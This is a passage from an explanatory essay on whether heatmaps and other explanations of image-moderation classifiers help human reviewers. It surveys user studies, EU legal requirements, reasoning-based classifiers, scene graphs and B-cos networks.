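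Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted their results for unaltered pictures to match how often the classifier is right in practice, which made heatmaps look better. On ImageNet, the classifier with a confidence threshold scored 80.79%, people who saw only its confidence scored 84.79%, and people with heatmaps scored up to 88.77%. On dog pictures, people with heatmaps still did worse than the classifier alone.

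Reweighting matters because people who saw explanations from the classifier tended to accept its labels more often. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of correct flags and 40% of wrong ones without heatmaps, and 90% and 60% with them. If 80 flags in 100 are correct, heatmaps raise his accuracy from 76% to 80%, although he catches fewer of the classifier's mistakes. If only 30 in 100 are correct, his accuracy falls from 66% to 55%. The same heatmaps could therefore raise accuracy on one service's queue and lower it on another's. Greater acceptance can't account for the whole gain on ImageNet, since users of the prominent-object maps rejected labels more often and still did well.

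In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found more evidence that explanations persuade people. They tested Grad-CAM and three kinds of classifier built to be interpretable, with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but no class name, they picked the correct one only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

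Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. They said a classifier without explanations would have to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it. If a platform asked its reviewers whether they wanted heatmaps, they could well say yes enthusiastically, regardless of how the heatmaps affected their decisions.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how HIVE tests two of its four methods, the ones that compare parts of a picture with training examples. It objects that people rate vague qualities inconsistently and that HIVE hid numbers the classifiers use. The second objection doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, but the headline figures combine results from several methods, so they are a rough guide to how people would respond to heatmaps alone.

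### When an accurate warning doesn't help

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested clinicians on deliberately faulty classifiers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the participants assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The first two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians from 13 US states to see the AI's predictions with or without explanations.

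Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they had an ordinary classifier's predictions and explanations. That figure includes the benefit of the predictions, so it overstates what the explanations added. With a biased classifier, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and the researchers found that explanations didn't prevent the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that drew attention to the classifiers' bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To catch the error, a clinician still had to notice the mark, realise that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, and trust his own judgement over the prediction. Similarly, a faithful map of the beach photograph might mark the logo, but a hurried reviewer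 who sees a swimmer and a score of 0.91 might still uphold the flag.

Another medical result suggests that maps may add little even when the classifier is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in a fixed order. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding maps wasn't statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, since the maps always came last. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

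### Moderators

None of the experiments above involved content moderators. The closest test with heatmaps used text rather than images. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked 283 crowdworkers to act as moderators and decide whether each of 12 tweets contained hate speech against Asian people. A classifier had flagged all 12. One group saw no explanation, one saw LIME highlights on the words, and one saw a reworded tweet that the classifier would not have flagged.

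The highlights seemed to make the work less unpleasant. The sum of six ratings of negative feelings rose by 3.42 points from before the task to after it without explanations, and by 1.70 with highlights. The difference was significant (p = 0.033), but the study's five measures and three conditions allow 15 comparisons. About one in 20 comparisons would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so the result needs repeating.

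The accuracy figures are harder to use. The study reports that highlights led to significantly more accurate decisions than reworded tweets did, with averages of 47.6% and 46.5%, but the reported effect size is about three times as large as the averages and their spread imply. Both averages are also below the 50% a moderator would have scored by approving every flag, since only six of the tweets were hateful according to the original labels. The researchers had picked the tweets the classifier was least confident about, which would make the task unusually hard.

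Other evidence on moderators is less direct. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites earlier research in which explaining why content broke a community's rules shortened the moderators' task. It also describes a tool that reduced moderators' distress by blurring images and letting them reveal parts as needed, which doesn't require explaining a classifier.

*Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) tested image explanations on posts about disasters. People named the right category 74% of the time when they saw only the parts of a picture that the new method had selected, against 62% for an older heatmap method. The comparison used 20 pictures, all of which the classifiers had labelled correctly, so it can't show whether the explanations expose mistakes. It also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

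A moderation service could settle the question for its own reviewers with a randomised trial. One group would see no attribution map, one the real map, and one a map from a program that ignores the classifier. Each group would need a known share of wrong flags so that the service could distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to agree with the classifier. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83% would take about 2,600 decisions per group, and more in practice, because one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other. A large platform's staff could make that many in a day or two.

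### What European law requires a service to explain

The uploader's position depends partly on what the service must tell her. Three European Union laws are relevant, and none requires a heatmap or any other account of individual pixels.

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The service must include the facts and circumstances it relied on and disclose any use of automated means, including whether they detected the content. If the content broke its terms, the service must identify the term and explain why the content violates it. It must also tell the user how to seek redress, and the statement must be precise enough for the user to do so effectively.

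For the beach photograph, a service could meet most of these duties without a heatmap by stating that a classifier flagged the picture, that a reviewer agreed, and which nudity rule they applied. If the service adds that the classifier reacted to the swimmer's torso, it is making a claim about the facts behind the decision, and that claim could be false if the heatmap is unfaithful.

Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain through an internal system, though most small companies are exempt. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't fully automate them. If a complaint shows that the original decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it. So the reviewer handling the appeal needs to judge the picture against the rule. An attribution map of the classifier's score might bias the reviewer towards upholding the original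 decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring an explanation of the classifier. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company's credit assessor had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

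The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is much closer to the edited pictures of the previous section than to a heatmap. If the beach photograph would have stayed below the threshold without its logo, the service could tell the uploader, and she could act on it.

This GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Hiding one holiday photograph probably doesn't qualify, while a ban that costs a seller her income might. Human review doesn't automatically take a decision outside the rule. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, C-634/21, the court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. A reviewer who approves nearly every flag might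 be relying on the flags that strongly.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Annex III doesn't include ordinary moderation of uploads.

Explanations based on changed inputs also have problems. The systematic review describes a study in which 118 non-experts preferred altered medical images to LIME and LRP maps on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction. In the hate-speech experiment, however, the reworded tweets increased agreement with anti-Asian statements compared with no explanation, and made Asian participants more uncomfortable than other participants. A service should therefore be careful about showing people altered versions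 of offensive material, even if a plain sentence about a logo is harmless.

### Classifiers that write their reasons

A service could use a system that states a reason with each decision instead of drawing a map afterward. The decision still has to depend on the stated reason. One way to check is to change what the reason names and see whether the decision changes accordingly.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two language models that take a written policy and the content to classify, then produce reasoning followed by a verdict. A service can change its policy without retraining the model, which an ordinary classifier doesn't allow. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the models as text classifiers, so they can't classify the beach photograph, although OpenAI uses a related internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to check generated images.

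The new models beat the larger gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's internal test, which required a correct answer under several policies at once. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that reasoning is slow and expensive. It therefore runs small classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on the content they select. The reasoning model's explanation then doesn't cover why the small classifier selected the item.

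OpenAI presents the reasoning as a way to understand the model's decisions, but the announcement reports no test of that. The reasoning comes before the verdict, so it can influence it, but the verdict might be the same whatever the reasoning contained. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, which encourages correct verdicts but not necessarily a truthful account of how the model reached them. A service could test this easily. If the reasoning cites a ban on selling weapons, an engineer can delete that clause from the policy and run the same post again. If the model still returns "violation" but cites another clause, it probably wasn't relying on the first one.

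*MoMoE* (2025) moderates text by having several models vote on a post. A language model then turns the record of their votes and confidence into a short explanation. The researchers checked 120 explanations and all of them matched the record, so the true failure rate is probably below about 2.5%. These explanations show how the votes produced the decision, which is useful when the models disagree, but they can't explain why any one model voted as it did.

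In *ICM-Assistant*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to images. They fine-tuned models that accept both pictures and text to follow a moderation rule and explain their decisions. They tried two rules about "sexy" images for children under 13, one on clothing and bare skin and the other on suggestive poses. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, these models learn the rule in training, so each rule needs its own fine-tuned model.

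Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-v1.5, from 79.4% to 98.7% on the stricter rule and from 68.0% to 97.1% on the looser one. On 10,740 user-uploaded advertising pictures, its accuracy rose from 89.6% to 95.8%. That result is good but less striking than it looks, because all but 1,443 of the pictures counted as "sexy", and a program that labelled every picture "sexy" would have scored 86.6%.

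(The scores for older detectors look wrong. The paper gives Stable Diffusion's safety checker an accuracy of 4.0% on these pictures, when a program that flagged nothing would have scored 13.4%.)

ICM-Assistant's stated reasons could not have affected its scores in the accuracy tests. The researchers asked the model whether the image was sexy, computed a score from the probabilities of its possible answers, and only then asked it to explain the reason. The explanation might still describe what the model used. A language model then graded the explanations against reasons from human moderators, which measures plausibility. *ExPO-HM* (2025), a study of hateful memes, likewise had people rate how helpful the written reasons were, with a human-written reason beside them for reference.

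### Scene graphs

A scene graph is a structured list of the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them, such as "man, aggressive, holding knife". In *SenBen*, Akyon and Temizel (2026) argue that a scene graph makes a good explanation because a person can check it and a program can apply rules to it. They labelled 13,999 frames from 157 films with scene graphs and 16 tags such as "violence", and trained a small model to produce both. The language model Gemini 3 Pro drafted the labels, and only one of the researchers corrected them.

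The model classified frames as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.847, compared with 0.664 for OpenAI's moderation service. It takes 733 milliseconds per frame on one graphics card, so it could process the 50,000 daily flags on the hypothetical platform from the previous section in about ten hours.

In Akyon and Temizel's best model, one part of the network generates the scene graph and a separate part computes the tags directly from image features. The tags therefore don't come from the graph, although the researchers write that the output is the explanation. They deliberately kept the two parts separate, and adding the part for tags raised the tag F1 score from 0.516 to 0.594. The model could tag a frame as violent while producing a graph with no weapon in it, and even when the graph contains a knife, the tag doesn't depend on it.

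A service could base its decisions on the graph instead of the tags, for instance by hiding any picture in which the graph includes someone stabbing a person. The explanation "we hid this because the system found a stabbing" would then necessarily give the real reason, even if the system had mistaken a paintbrush for a knife, and the uploader could point out the error. But the model found only about 24% of the relevant relations, so such a rule would miss most stabbings. The uploader would still not know which pixels led the system to report a knife, though she would hardly need to.

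### Classifiers whose calculation is the map

Some image classifiers produce an attribution map as part of computing their scores. BagNet, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested, scores many small regions separately for each class, adds up the scores, and chooses the class with the highest total. The regional scores form the map. If the region containing a logo contributes 2 points, removing that contribution lowers the total by exactly 2. The map doesn't explain how the network scored each region. BagNet also can't easily represent a rule such as "a gun with a price tag" if the gun and the tag are too far apart to share a region.

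B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in *B-cos Networks* (2022), keep the ordinary layout of a deep network but change what each unit computes. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the products. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and computes

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w \cdot x$$

The cosine is 1 when the inputs match the pattern in the weights exactly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. With $B = 2$, the unit keeps 90% of its output at a cosine of 0.9 and 10% at a cosine of 0.1. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they respond to, which makes the maps easier to read.

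For any particular picture, the whole network amounts to multiplying the pixel values by one set of weights, $W(x)$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i W_i(x)\,x_i$$

The terms of this sum form the map, and they add up to the score exactly, without sampling or choosing a filler. The network receives each colour value together with its complement, so black pixels have some values of 1, which keeps them from automatically getting zero attribution. Böhle and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracy similar to that of conventional networks. A service would still have to train a new classifier.

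The terms really are the ones that the network adds up for that picture. The weights depend on the picture, though, so the map doesn't necessarily predict what happens when the picture changes. The two-cue classifier can be written in this form in more than one way:

$$s + w - sw \;=\; \left(1 - \tfrac{w}{2}\right)s + \left(1 - \tfrac{s}{2}\right)w \;=\; 1\cdot s + (1-s)\,w$$

When both cues are fully present, the first version assigns 0.5 each to the skin and the logo, while the second assigns 1 to the skin and 0 to the logo. Each map exactly describes a network that computes the score in that way. Someone who read the second map as advice would be right that removing the logo wouldn't lower the score, but wrong to expect that covering the skin would.
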